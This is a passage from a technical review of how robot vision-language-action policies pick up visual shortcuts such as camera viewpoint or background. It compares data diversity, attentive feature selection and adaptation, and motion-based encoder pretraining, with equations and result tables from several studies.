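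The third object does not logically rule out the shortcut. A policy could pick up the third object when the instruction names it and otherwise go by the camera viewpoint, and this rule would fit every demonstration. If the third object makes up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information falls only from 1 to 0.4. But the bridge data make this mixed rule more complex than always following the instruction, since the policy now has to use the instruction anyway. The synthetic views do rule out the shortcut by showing each task from both sides, but they may contain rendering errors.

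In another experiment, the banana always appeared with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon with the right camera and a bare table. Xing and colleagues cut objects out of the images, filled in the background, and pasted a different object in the same place, so the recorded movement still roughly fit. They then put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. Before this augmentation, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.8 on the real robot and 1.0 in Simpler, and the augmentation lowered both. In Simpler they measured only the shortcut, not task success, because precise editing was too difficult there.

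### Different policies trained on the same data

All these experiments vary the data. Xing and colleagues did not compare encoders or training objectives, so they could not show that the data alone determine whether a policy learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by training several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each with its own viewpoint. They also replaced the human scores with a fixed rule that counts a trial as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl position when it first closes.

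When the views differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99 per cent of swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, never did. Replacing only SmolVLA's vision-language backbone with an earlier version raised the rate to 45 per cent. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, the backbone with the best general benchmark scores, also took the shortcut often. The same demonstrations can therefore produce very different policies. SmolVLA still completed only 10 per cent of the swapped trials, so it mostly failed for some other reason, perhaps because it could not act accurately from the unfamiliar view.

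To see where the shortcut arises, Gerigk and colleagues compared the policy's internal state in a swapped trial with its average state in each of the two training pairings. One pairing shares the trial's instruction and the other its view. If $d_{\text{task}}$ and $d_{\text{cue}}$ are the distances to these two averages and $D$ is the distance between them, the action margin is

$$m = \frac{d_{\text{task}} - d_{\text{cue}}}{D},$$

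which is positive when the state is closer to the pairing with the same view. Over 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint gap, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. By blocking one input at a time, the researchers found that image information pushed the state towards the view's task in the early layers of all three policies they examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers. In π0 this correction was weak or absent.

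Their remedy, task scrubbing, changes the training but not the demonstrations. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the averaged image features. Its training signal reaches the visual pathway with the sign reversed, which trains the pathway to make the task harder to identify. The table shows the results for the largest viewpoint gap, in per cent, before and after scrubbing.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Out-of-distribution success | In-distribution success |
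|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, earlier backbone | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so scrubbing had not erased the cue. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the cue kept changing during training while the instruction stayed the same, which made the instruction easier to learn from. On a real robot, they paired each target with a cup colour and a background. SmolVLA with the earlier backbone took the shortcut in every swapped trial before scrubbing and completed all of them afterwards.

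The method needs task labels, and it failed in one of three training runs with π0.5. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by its results on swapped pairings, so anyone using the method needs a way to test such pairings. All the experiments involved just two tasks. With hundreds of tasks, some differences between images will be relevant to the action, and scrubbing could suppress those too.

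The training objective also matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repeated the viewpoint test with several objectives. Their plain VLA never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Training it to also predict an ordinary video encoder's features of future frames left success at zero and the score at 0.65. When the target features came from an encoder trained to ignore viewpoint, background and camera settings, success rose to 0.44 and the score fell to 0.06. That encoder learned what to ignore from pairs of clips that showed the same events under different conditions, so the remedy still relied on data in which appearance varied independently of the task, although these data came from other robots and simulators.

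### Which correlations data collection can break

Correlations between a task and its room or objects are among the more practical to break. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which only 1,600 demonstrations, 50 in each of 32 environments with a different object in each, gave about 90 per cent success in new environments with new objects. On a pouring task, going from one environment to sixteen raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74, while adding objects within the sixteen environments made no difference. Other kinds of variety may matter less, and *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) argues that some can confound training.

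Camera views are easy to separate from tasks because several cameras can film the same demonstration, as *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes. If every task appears from every camera, the view no longer predicts the task. Getting a policy to succeed from new viewpoints is much harder. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), a hundredfold increase in simulated environments raised the success rate only from 0.27 to 0.43.

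To separate scenes from instructions, researchers have to record several tasks in the same scene. Existing benchmarks rarely require this. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gave VLAs new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and found that they often carried out the task they had learned for that scene. Changing the instruction on an existing recording takes less work, but *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) notes that the new pair may lack a demonstrated action. Words in the instruction can also be shortcuts. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the VLA GR00T-N1.6 had learned to move down at the word "red", a shortcut that more varied backgrounds would not fix. It followed every spatial instruction but only 5 per cent of those that named a colour.

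Recording every combination of conditions is impractical. Four factors with five values each make 625 combinations, but varying one factor at a time from a common starting point takes only 17. The smaller set is enough only if the policy can combine what it has learned about each factor. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) finds that policies can do this, but on a real robot they depended on earlier robot datasets.

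If a dataset contains some counterexamples, giving them more weight may be enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book out sideways or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Sideways pulls were more common in front of a white background, and the robot succeeded in 44 per cent of tests against that background. The researchers identified the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalanced the dataset, which raised success to 84 per cent. Reweighting could not have repaired the two-bag data, which contain no counterexamples.

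The robot itself is harder to separate from its surroundings, because few laboratories can move their robots to many other laboratories. Xing and colleagues recommend keeping such factors constant and varying the ones that matter more. A constant factor cannot become a shortcut, but the policy may still fail when that factor changes, as in the earlier brightness example.

Some correlations come from the action itself. Braking turns on the brake light whoever drives and wherever they go, so no collection of ordinary demonstrations can separate the two. Someone has to mask the light or let the policy act to test which cue works. But practice alone may not be enough. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a grocery-packing policy trained on exploratory data packed an item that the instruction had not named in 3 of 20 trials before online practice and in none afterwards. A policy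 trained on standard demonstrations still paid little attention to the named item after the same kind of practice.

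## The view that the policy should select and adapt the features

A policy can also become more robust without changes to its encoder or demonstrations, as the cube-pushing policy did once it had an attentive readout. Proponents of this view consider that case typical. They argue that strong encoders already capture the information needed for manipulation, and that policies fail because they also take in the rest of what the encoder captures. They therefore think researchers should improve how policies select features, or adjust the features slightly, before inventing a new pretraining objective.

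The view is attractive because selecting features and adapting them both require few resources. A selector is small, it can learn from existing demonstrations, and researchers can attach it to a better encoder when one appears. If the view is right, a new readout or a light adjustment to the features should recover most of the success that a policy loses when the scene changes.

### A trained query in place of global pooling

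The usual readouts summarise the image with the encoder's class token or with the average of its patch features. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, replace this summary with one that the policy learns. The frozen encoder outputs a matrix $F$ with one row per patch. One learned matrix, $W_K$, turns each row into a key, and another, $W_V$, turns it into a value. The readout compares every key with a trained query $q$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values:

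$$z = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The behaviour cloning loss trains $q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ together with the rest of the policy, so nobody has to label the relevant patches. The query is the same for every image, and several heads, each with its own part of the query, can look for different things.

Suppose an image has 196 patches and four of them show a mug. Averaging gives the other 192 patches 98 per cent of the weight, so a new tablecloth that shifts their values by 1 shifts the summary by 0.98. Now suppose a trained query scores the mug's patches at 6 and the rest at 0. Each mug patch gets a weight of

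$$\frac{e^{6}}{4e^{6} + 192} \approx 0.22,$$

and the other 192 together get 0.11, so the same tablecloth shifts the summary by only 0.11. This protection depends on the keys. If a single patch of an unfamiliar object scores 8, it takes 62 per cent of the weight by itself. The example also assumes that the mug's own features stay the same, although a transformer mixes some information from the surroundings into every patch.

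Tsagkas and colleagues tested the readout with 14 frozen encoders on ten Meta-World tasks, both in the original scenes and under random lighting and 30 tabletop textures absent from training. In the original scenes, the readout raised average success only from 63.1 to 66.4 per cent. Under the changed conditions, it gave the best result for all but three encoders and roughly tripled success with some, including MAE and VIP. They infer from the small gain in the original scenes that the readout makes better use of existing features rather than creating new ones.

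Other trained or spatial readouts did worse. Spatial softmax, which reduces each feature channel to the image coordinates where it responds most, helped slightly in the original scenes but did worse than the plain features under the shifts for all but three encoders. TokenLearner, which computes its weights from the image instead of from a fixed query, did poorly everywhere. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that its weights become unstable when the image looks unfamiliar. But TokenLearner also loses position information through averaging and normally trains together with its encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixed query.

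In a test on a real arm, two policies using DINOv3 features learned to put a small box into a tin from 60 demonstrations without distractors. When up to seven unfamiliar household items were added, the ordinary policy's score fell from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent, while the score of the policy with the trained query fell from 85.0 to 75.0 per cent. Each score comes from 20 trials, with half credit for picking up the box.

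Burns and colleagues found that an encoder's own attention to objects predicted robustness. In the Meta-World experiments, the share of attention on the robot and the task's objects correlated with success under shift at 0.81. Attention entropy, which is high when the weights are spread out, correlated with it at −0.87. These figures fit the view, although focused attention could also be a by-product of features that are robust for another reason.

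### Dividing the scene into slots

A single query produces one summary. Object-centric slots instead divide the scene into a fixed number of parts, ideally one per object, and let the policy choose among them. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, add such slots to a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Each of the $K$ slots has a query $q_i$, and each patch $n$ divides its attention among the slots:

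$$A_{in} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(q_j \cdot k_n / \sqrt{D})},$$

where $k_n$ is the patch's key and $D$ its length. The shares of a patch sum to one, so a slot that claims the mug's patches leaves little of them for the others. Each slot becomes a weighted combination of the patches it claimed, and the competition repeats with the updated slots. The training signal comes from reconstructing DINOv2's own features from the slots, which favours groups of patches that belong together. The policy then receives ten slots in place of 196 patch vectors.

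Chapin and colleagues trained one version of the slots on everyday photographs and another on robot videos, then froze both. The table shows percentage success rates after the scene changed. Theia is an encoder distilled from several other vision models.

| Features | Meta-World: distractors | Meta-World: textures | Meta-World: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
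| DINOv2 patches | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia patches | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots trained on photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots trained on robot video | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

The first and third rows share the same backbone, but the slots did much better under new textures and lighting. Some of the gain may come from the slots also passing information from one frame to the next. The slots needed their own training stage, which slightly supports the view of those who would rather fix the encoder, although the training target was still DINOv2's features.

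Distractors were the exception. Chapin and colleagues found that in cluttered Meta-World scenes, the slots for the gripper or the target also included patches of unfamiliar objects. The number of slots is fixed, so when a scene contains more objects than slots, some slots have to cover several objects. They therefore varied the number of slots, $K$, for the version trained on robot video and trained a new policy each time. Success among distractors was 34 per cent with four slots and 60 per cent with twenty. But success in the original scenes dropped from 76 per cent with ten slots to about 61 per cent with more. In an uncluttered scene, the spare slots split useful objects into parts, and the policy has to learn which parts matter.

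With twenty slots, distractors barely reduce the policy's performance, but that performance is lower to begin with, and Theia's ordinary patches still did better in clutter. Chapin and colleagues propose combining fine and coarse slots and adapting the number of slots to the scene. They also want a mechanism that separates relevant new objects from background, since adding slots alone leaves that task to the policy.

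### Crops, repainted scenes and hidden obstacles

Some methods remove irrelevant parts of the image before the policy processes it. *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a module called Seeker to decide which region to keep. Seeker's query depends on the task and the robot's state, because the relevant region changes once the arm has, for example, grasped a cup. The query attends to patch features from a frozen DINOv3 encoder and is updated with the result, and this process is repeated two more times. Seeker is trained through a temporary action head that predicts the demonstrated actions from the selected features. It then finds the smallest set of patches that holds 80 per cent of the attention and crops the main camera's image to a box around them. A separate policy learns from the crop and the complete wrist image.

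On three real tasks, policies with Seeker succeeded in 76.7 per cent of trials under training conditions and 60.0 per cent under new lighting or backgrounds. The best alternative, which cropped around predicted gripper positions, succeeded in 48.3 and 20.0 per cent. The Seeker policies also trained on images with random textures blended in, mostly outside the selected region, so the crop does not account for the whole difference. Their lowest success rate was 35 per cent, on a task with coffee beans and a white cup against a new background.

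Zhuang and colleagues compared versions of their method in simulation without any shift. The full version averaged 62.6 per cent over six tasks. A policy that received the whole image together with the box's position and size averaged 39.4 per cent, and one that used Seeker's attention-weighted features without a crop averaged 41.6 per cent. Removing the rest of the image therefore helped much more than giving it less weight. They did not repeat this comparison under new textures or lighting, the conditions in which the trained query of Tsagkas and colleagues had made a difference.

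Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, remove even the colours of the objects that remain. A segmentation model, SAM3, finds the robot and the target object from text prompts. The method then paints the robot in one fixed colour, the target in another and everything else black. With masks $M_r$ and $M_o$ that do not overlap and colours $c_r$ and $c_o$, the policy's input is

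$$\tilde{o} = M_r\, c_r + M_o\, c_o.$$

This formula does not use the original colours, so a new tablecloth can affect the policy only if it changes the masks. In a simulated lifting task, changing the table's colour cut the success rate of a policy trained on ordinary images from 98.7 to 18.4 per cent, while a policy trained on repainted images scored 90.7 per cent. In a grasping task with distractors around the object, the success rate was 15.0 per cent with ordinary images and 93.3 per cent with repainted ones. On a real arm, in two changed versions of a cabinet-closing task, the rates were 45.0 and 48.3 per cent with ordinary images, and 78.3 and 75.0 per cent with repainted ones.

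Repainting also discards useful information. On two of the simulated tasks it lowered success under training conditions, probably because painting the target one colour hides its surface. A variant that fills the target with estimated depth reduced these losses, and on a microwave-closing task it raised success under new table colours from 83.6 to 90.9 per cent. The cabinet results above used this variant. SAM3 needed some fine-tuning on labelled masks from the training scenes.

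The larger risk is that the method hides something the robot has to avoid. *RoboMP-DINOv2* tests this by having an arm place a can at a new position, with or without an obstacle in the way. A policy that received only the 3D points of the selected objects and the arm succeeded 84 per cent of the time when the path was clear and 7 per cent when it was blocked. Repainting would turn the same obstacle black unless someone included it in the prompts. The risk is lower with Seeker because its crop follows whatever predicts the demonstrated actions, but it could still cut out a kind of obstacle that never appeared in the demonstrations.

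The remedy in *RoboMP-DINOv2* is to use masks as prompts and keep the whole image. The encoder computes a feature vector $F_{uv}$ for every location. Each mask $M^{(r)}$, such as the one for the can or the one for the goal, has a learned vector $e_r$, and the encoder adds that vector wherever the mask applies:

$$S_{uv} = F_{uv} + P_{uv} + \sum_r M^{(r)}_{uv}\, e_r,$$

where $P_{uv}$ encodes the location. A small transformer then relates marked and unmarked patches to each other, so the policy can learn that an unmarked obstacle lies between the can and its goal. This policy succeeded 86 per cent of the time on the clear path and 83 per cent on the blocked one. With added clutter, the average over seven settings was 59.7 per cent, compared with 41.0 for a standard DINOv2 policy.

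Keeping the whole scene hurts performance when nothing outside the selected objects matters. On a simple cube-placing task, the hard 3D masks reached 85 per cent and the prompts reached 54 per cent, although the 3D method also had the advantage of depth information.

The masks do not stop a policy from memorising the colours of the objects, so *RoboMP-DINOv2* adds a training step that fills only the selected objects with random colours. With object colours that the policies had never seen, its success rate averaged 72.5 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for a DINOv2 policy that randomised the colours of the whole image.

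Randomising everything can also destroy a cue the robot needs. In a kitchen task, a green stove light meant the robot should remove the pot, and a red light meant it should add butter. The policy with local randomisation succeeded in 88 and 71 per cent of these trials, while the policy with global randomisation succeeded in 25 and 19 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this benefit comes from selection. The encoder trained together with the policy, and the masks came from the simulator during training and from a detector at test time. On a tool-pulling task with new colours and clutter, local randomisation without masks in the encoder scored 34 per cent and the complete method scored 38 per cent, so most of the benefit on that task came from the augmentation.

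### Adjusting the encoder and altering its images

Adaptation changes the features themselves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this while training few new parameters. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and $r = 8$, the correction has 16,384 parameters and the matrix itself more than a million. The correction can therefore change the features only in a few directions, which limits how far the encoder can drift from its pretraining.

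*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines LoRA with image augmentation in a small world-action model built on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the V-JEPA encoder. The table shows success rates in per cent on two axes of LIBERO-Plus. Camera dropout randomly withholds one camera's image during training.

| Encoder and training images | Camera dropout | New camera viewpoint | Sensor noise |
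|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original images | wrist only | 11.4 | 42.0 |
| Frozen, original images | either camera | 43.8 | 67.1 |
| LoRA, original images | either camera | 43.9 | 73.3 |
| Frozen, augmented images | either camera | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, augmented images | either camera | 72.5 | 83.6 |

With either-camera dropout, LoRA raised success under new viewpoints by only 0.1 points, from 43.8 per cent with the frozen encoder to 43.9. With augmentation as well, success was 72.5 per cent. The frozen encoder in the first row reached only 11.4 per cent, but that row used different camera dropout, so comparing it with the third row makes LoRA's effect look much larger than it was. A policy that sometimes loses the main camera in training has to learn to work from the wrist camera, which probably explains why it copes better when the main view changes.

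The variants also differ in how they were trained. The first two used features stored in advance and trained for 90,000 updates, while the other three ran the encoder during training and had 120,000. Each result comes from a single training run, and Clémente and colleagues describe such comparisons as differences between whole recipes. A two-point gap therefore means little, but the 30-point difference from augmentation is hard to attribute to the other training differences or to variation between runs.

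The augmented images varied in brightness, contrast and colour, and some had blur or fog. Others simulated rotations of the main camera by up to four degrees. The policy had therefore trained on mild versions of the test conditions. The frozen features contained enough information for the policy to handle a new viewpoint, which supports part of the view. However, the policy learned to use that information only when its training images varied, and advocates of better data would count that as evidence for their own position.

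Clémente and colleagues also removed one component at a time from their final recipe. RoboTwin's randomised scenes add clutter and new textures to tasks that the policy learned in clean scenes.

| Change to the final recipe | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 33.1 |
| No image augmentation | 66.5 | 18.0 |
| No LoRA | 74.8 | 32.1 |
| No camera dropout | 75.5 | 35.9 |
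| No prediction of future features | 75.0 | 30.2 |
| Features of a video generator in place of V-JEPA | 68.9 | 4.7 |

LoRA helped on LIBERO-Plus overall, although it did not help with new viewpoints in the earlier comparison. The strongest evidence against the view is in the last row, where the policies used features from the part of the Wan2.2 video generator that compresses images for later reconstruction. These policies kept the other robustness measures but almost always failed in RoboTwin's randomised scenes. Augmentation and adaptation did not make up for features that suited the task poorly, so the claim that the features are already sufficient depends on which encoder a policy starts with.

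The LIBERO-Plus figures in this second table also contain an error from the benchmark itself. Clémente and colleagues found that its released evaluator adds stray text such as "light 1" to 8,493 of the 10,030 instructions. When they removed the text, their small policy's score rose from 80.0 to 86.3 per cent, and the score of Fast-WAM, a policy based on a video generator, rose from 51.5 to 70.8. Published scores on the appearance axes can therefore reflect a policy's reaction to the stray text as well as its vision.

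### A selector can select the shortcut

The same behaviour cloning loss trains both the query and the rest of the policy. In the two-bag data, a query that attends to the edge of the table can identify the camera and therefore the task. A sharper selector might even make this shortcut easier to learn, since it can give more weight to a cue that average pooling would dilute.

Zhuang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in Seeker. When they trained it on unaltered images, its attention settled on irrelevant visual details after 10,000 updates. They now blend random textures into half of the images from the first update, because early biases had time to form when the textures were introduced gradually. Seeker also gains little from attending to the image when the robot's own state is enough to predict the next action. For such cases, they recommend demonstrations with more varied positions.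 In preliminary experiments, a temporary hint about where the gripper was heading also restored useful attention.

Methods that select objects by name do not have to learn which objects to select from correlated data. With repainted images, the bag that the instruction does not mention would disappear into the black background. But the outline of the arm would still look different from each camera, so the policy could still use the camera view to choose its movement. These methods also require someone to know in advance which objects matter.

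None of these five studies trained its selector on demonstrations in which an irrelevant cue identified the task, so their success rates show that selection protects a policy from unfamiliar appearance, but not whether it prevents shortcut learning. The task scrubbing of Gerigk and colleagues is the closest test of adaptation against a real shortcut. It needed an extra training signal because the action loss alone did not penalize the policy for using the shortcut.

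## The view that encoders should be trained on motion

A policy can use only the information its encoder supplies. Some researchers therefore propose pretraining encoders to predict movement. A robot's actions often change where objects are but rarely change their colour. Pushing a red mug, for example, takes the same motion as pushing a blue one and has the same result. An encoder that has learned to predict movement should keep the mug's position and shape, which the policy needs, and give less weight to its colour and texture.

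Training on motion could also avoid some drawbacks of the other remedies. Augmentation makes an encoder less sensitive only to changes that somebody thought to simulate, and breaking correlations in the demonstrations usually requires more recording. Most videos contain movement, and software can extract it without human labels. If appearance then accounts for a smaller share of the features, a policy should depend on it less, as the linear model did when its encoder represented the shortcut more weakly.

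### Four objectives and what they predict

Optical flow gives every pixel a displacement between two frames. Methods for estimating it usually start from brightness constancy, the assumption that a point looks equally bright before and after it moves. If $I_t(p)$ is the brightness at pixel $p$ in frame $t$ and $f(p)$ is the displacement, then

$$I_{t+1}\big(p + f(p)\big) = I_t(p).$$

To train a network on flow, researchers compare its prediction $\hat f$ with a reference flow $f$, which comes from a simulator or from an existing flow network that acts as a teacher. A common loss is the end-point error, the average distance between the two displacements over all pixels $P$:

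$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big\lVert \hat f(p) - f(p)\big\rVert_2.$$

If a pixel moved 3 to the right and 4 down and the network predicts no movement, the error at that pixel is 5.

Flow covers every pixel over a single step, whereas a point track follows one physical point through many frames. For $N$ points over $T$ frames, with true positions $x_i^k$ and predicted positions $\hat x_i^k$, a typical loss is

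$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{track}} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big\lVert \hat x_i^k - x_i^k\big\rVert.$$

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Masquerade. It overlays a two-armed robot on first-person videos of people and pretrains an encoder to predict where points on that robot will go.

In inverse dynamics, the network has to work out which action $a_t$ led from one observation to the next. The encoder $\phi$ processes both observations, and a small network $h$ predicts the action from the two sets of features:

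$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})\big) - a_t\big\rVert^2.$$

V-JEPA uses latent prediction. An encoder $E_\theta$ processes the visible parts $x$ of a video, and a predictor $P$ estimates the feature vectors at the hidden positions $M$. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, computes the targets from the complete video $y$. Zhang and colleagues give the loss as

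$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\big\lVert P(E_\theta(x))_i - \operatorname{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)_i\big)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ blocks the gradient through the target. Together with the slow updates, this helps prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same features and prediction becomes trivial.

| Objective | Target | Source of the target | Can the target contain colour? |
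|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | displacement of each pixel | simulator or flow network | no |
| Point tracks | positions of points over time | simulator or tracker | no |
| Inverse dynamics | the robot's action | recorded actions | no |
| Latent prediction | features of hidden parts of a video | slow copy of the encoder | yes |

Only optical flow and point tracks use movement itself as the training target. Inverse dynamics trains the network to infer a command from movement. A robot can receive a command without anything moving, as when its gripper pushes against a locked drawer, and an object can move without a command, as when a person slides a mug across the table. Inverse dynamics also needs recorded actions, which ordinary videos lack.

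In latent prediction, the target contains whatever the slow copy of the encoder represents. Suppose its features for a hidden patch are 0.4 for a mug's position and 1 for its colour. A prediction of (0.5, 1) has an error of 0.1, and (0.5, 0) has an error of 1.1, so the predictor has to get the colour right too. Colour is also easy to predict, because a mug that is red in the visible parts of the video is nearly always red in the hidden parts. V-JEPA may still learn a lot about movement, but its loss does not favour movement over appearance.

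### Why recolouring leaves the flow unchanged

Suppose someone recolours both frames in the same way, using a function $r$ that replaces each colour with another. If a point had the same colour before and after it moved, it still does:

$$r\big(I_{t+1}(p + f(p))\big) = r\big(I_t(p)\big).$$

Suppose two pairs of frames show the same motion and differ only in whether the mug is red or blue. The true flow is the same for both pairs, so an encoder trained to predict flow can give the two mugs identical features without increasing the loss. The same is true for inverse dynamics, because the robot's action is also the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to masked reconstruction, where the target pixels change with the mug's color, or to latent prediction, where the target features may change.

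The choice between a pixel loss and a flow loss matters most when an encoder has limited capacity. Suppose it can encode only one fact about a mug that covers 400 pixels, either whether the mug is light or dark or whether it shifts slightly to the left or right, which changes 40 pixels along its edges. With a pixel loss that counts each wrong pixel equally, omitting the colour produces ten times as much error as omitting the shift. With a flow loss, omitting the colour produces no error, while omitting the shift produces an error at all 400 pixels. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) cites a similar hypothesis, that models trained only to predict frames tend to favour visual fidelity over accurate dynamics.

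Real encoders output hundreds of numbers for each patch, so they can represent both motion and colour. If the flow decoder ignores the numbers that encode colour, those numbers do not affect the loss, and training does not push them towards zero. The flow loss therefore neither rewards nor penalises an encoder for representing colour for its own sake. Colour is likely to be present from the start, as it was in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. Some of it may fade during training, but the loss does not guarantee that.

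Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017), in *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, measured how much recolouring videos affects networks that classify human actions. One network received the ordinary frames and another received only the optical flow. The researchers tested both on videos converted to greyscale and then given a random colour map, and on a milder version with rescaled colour channels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

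| Input | Original colours | Random colour map | Rescaled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85.4 | 34.2 | 62.7 |
| Optical flow | 86.9 | 84.3 | 85.7 |

This experiment shows that flow itself hardly depends on colour, but not that an encoder trained to predict flow has the same property. The classifier received flow computed by a separate algorithm, not the frames themselves. A robot's encoder does receive the coloured images, and the policy uses the encoder's internal features instead of the predicted flow.

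Optical flow used as a training target also contains information about shape. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues shuffled video frames before computing the flow, so that it no longer matched real movement. Action-recognition accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent, still far above chance, which was about 1 per cent. They conclude that flow's value comes more from its invariance to appearance than from the movement it records, since shuffled flow still captures the shapes of moving objects. An encoder trained on flow may therefore learn outlines that it can also use in still images.

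The advantage of training on motion may shrink as datasets grow. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues cite evidence that networks using only optical flow fall behind those using images on very large training sets. They suggest that a large set already shows actions under varied lighting, clothing and backgrounds. Most robot datasets have much less variety, so invariance to appearance should matter more for them.

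### Texture, still objects and moving cameras

The flow target contains no texture, but a network needs texture to compute it. For small movements, brightness constancy is approximately

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements, $I_x$ and $I_y$ describe how brightness changes across the image, and $I_t$ describes how it changes over time. On a plain white tablecloth all three are zero, so any displacement fits. On the edge of a vertical stripe, $I_y$ is zero. If $I_x = 5$ and $I_t = -10$, then $u$ must be 2, but $v$ could be anything. Only a pattern that varies in both directions determines the whole displacement. Elsewhere, a flow network has to fill in the answer from the surroundings.

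To predict flow well, an encoder must process texture finely enough to match points between frames. It may discard the texture afterwards, but the loss does not require this. Lighting changes between frames cause a further problem. A moving shadow alters the brightness of a stationary table, and a flow estimator can mistake this for movement of the table.

Objects that never move provide little training signal. In a demonstration of placing a mug on a plate, the plate may stay still throughout. If the camera is fixed, the flow is zero on both the plate and the table around it, so an encoder can predict the flow there perfectly without representing where the plate is. The policy still needs the plate's position to put the mug down.

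Researchers also have to decide whose movement the network should learn. In *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019) trained a small flow network for simulated robot arms that had to catch or bounce balls. They kept the arm still while collecting training images, so that the flow came mainly from the ball. On two three-dimensional tasks, agents given this flow learned to play, while agents given one image or two stacked images did not. In a simpler catching task, the advantage grew with the ball's speed. Flow is less useful for objects on a table, since most of them stay still until the robot touches them.

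*FlowWAM* (2026), by contrast, computes the flow for its robot demonstrations from simulated images. Its training pipeline replays the recorded joint movements in a simulator and renders the robot alone against a static background. This removes the effects of background, lighting and object movement, so the target depends very little on appearance. However, the target also contains no information about the objects the robot handles, such as a mug in its gripper.

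Camera motion can account for most of the error in predicting optical flow. Suppose a wrist camera turns so that the whole image shifts by 8 pixels, while an object that covers a tenth of the image moves 4 pixels further in the same direction. A network that predicts no movement has an average end-point error of $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 12 = 8.4$. A network that predicts a shift of 8 everywhere has an error of only $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. The network can remove 95 per cent of the error by learning about the camera and ignoring the object. Learning about the camera is partly useful, because near things shift further than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the flow contains information about depth, but it doesn't teach the network how objects respond to actions.

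Videos from head-mounted cameras have the same problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that hand positions measured relative to the camera combine the hand's movement with the camera's. *FlowWAM* has no robot-only flow for its wrist cameras, so it fills those parts of the target with a constant.

The reference flow can also be wrong or incomplete. *3DFlowAction* (2025), which uses three-dimensional flow, has difficulty modeling flexible objects because they hide parts of themselves and move in complicated ways. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues compared several flow methods and found that average end-point error poorly predicted how well each method supported action recognition. Accuracy at the edges of moving objects and for small displacements mattered more. Small displacements probably matter for robots too, since an object that starts to slip from a gripper moves only slightly at first. *FlowWAM*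 sets displacements below half a pixel to zero to suppress noise, which could also remove such movements.

### Guessing movement from a single image

Many policies give their encoder one image at a time, so it can't measure movement, but it can still learn which things tend to move. Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*, took this idea from research on human vision. Infants and people who have just gained sight tend to split still objects into too many parts, but group the parts correctly once the object moves.

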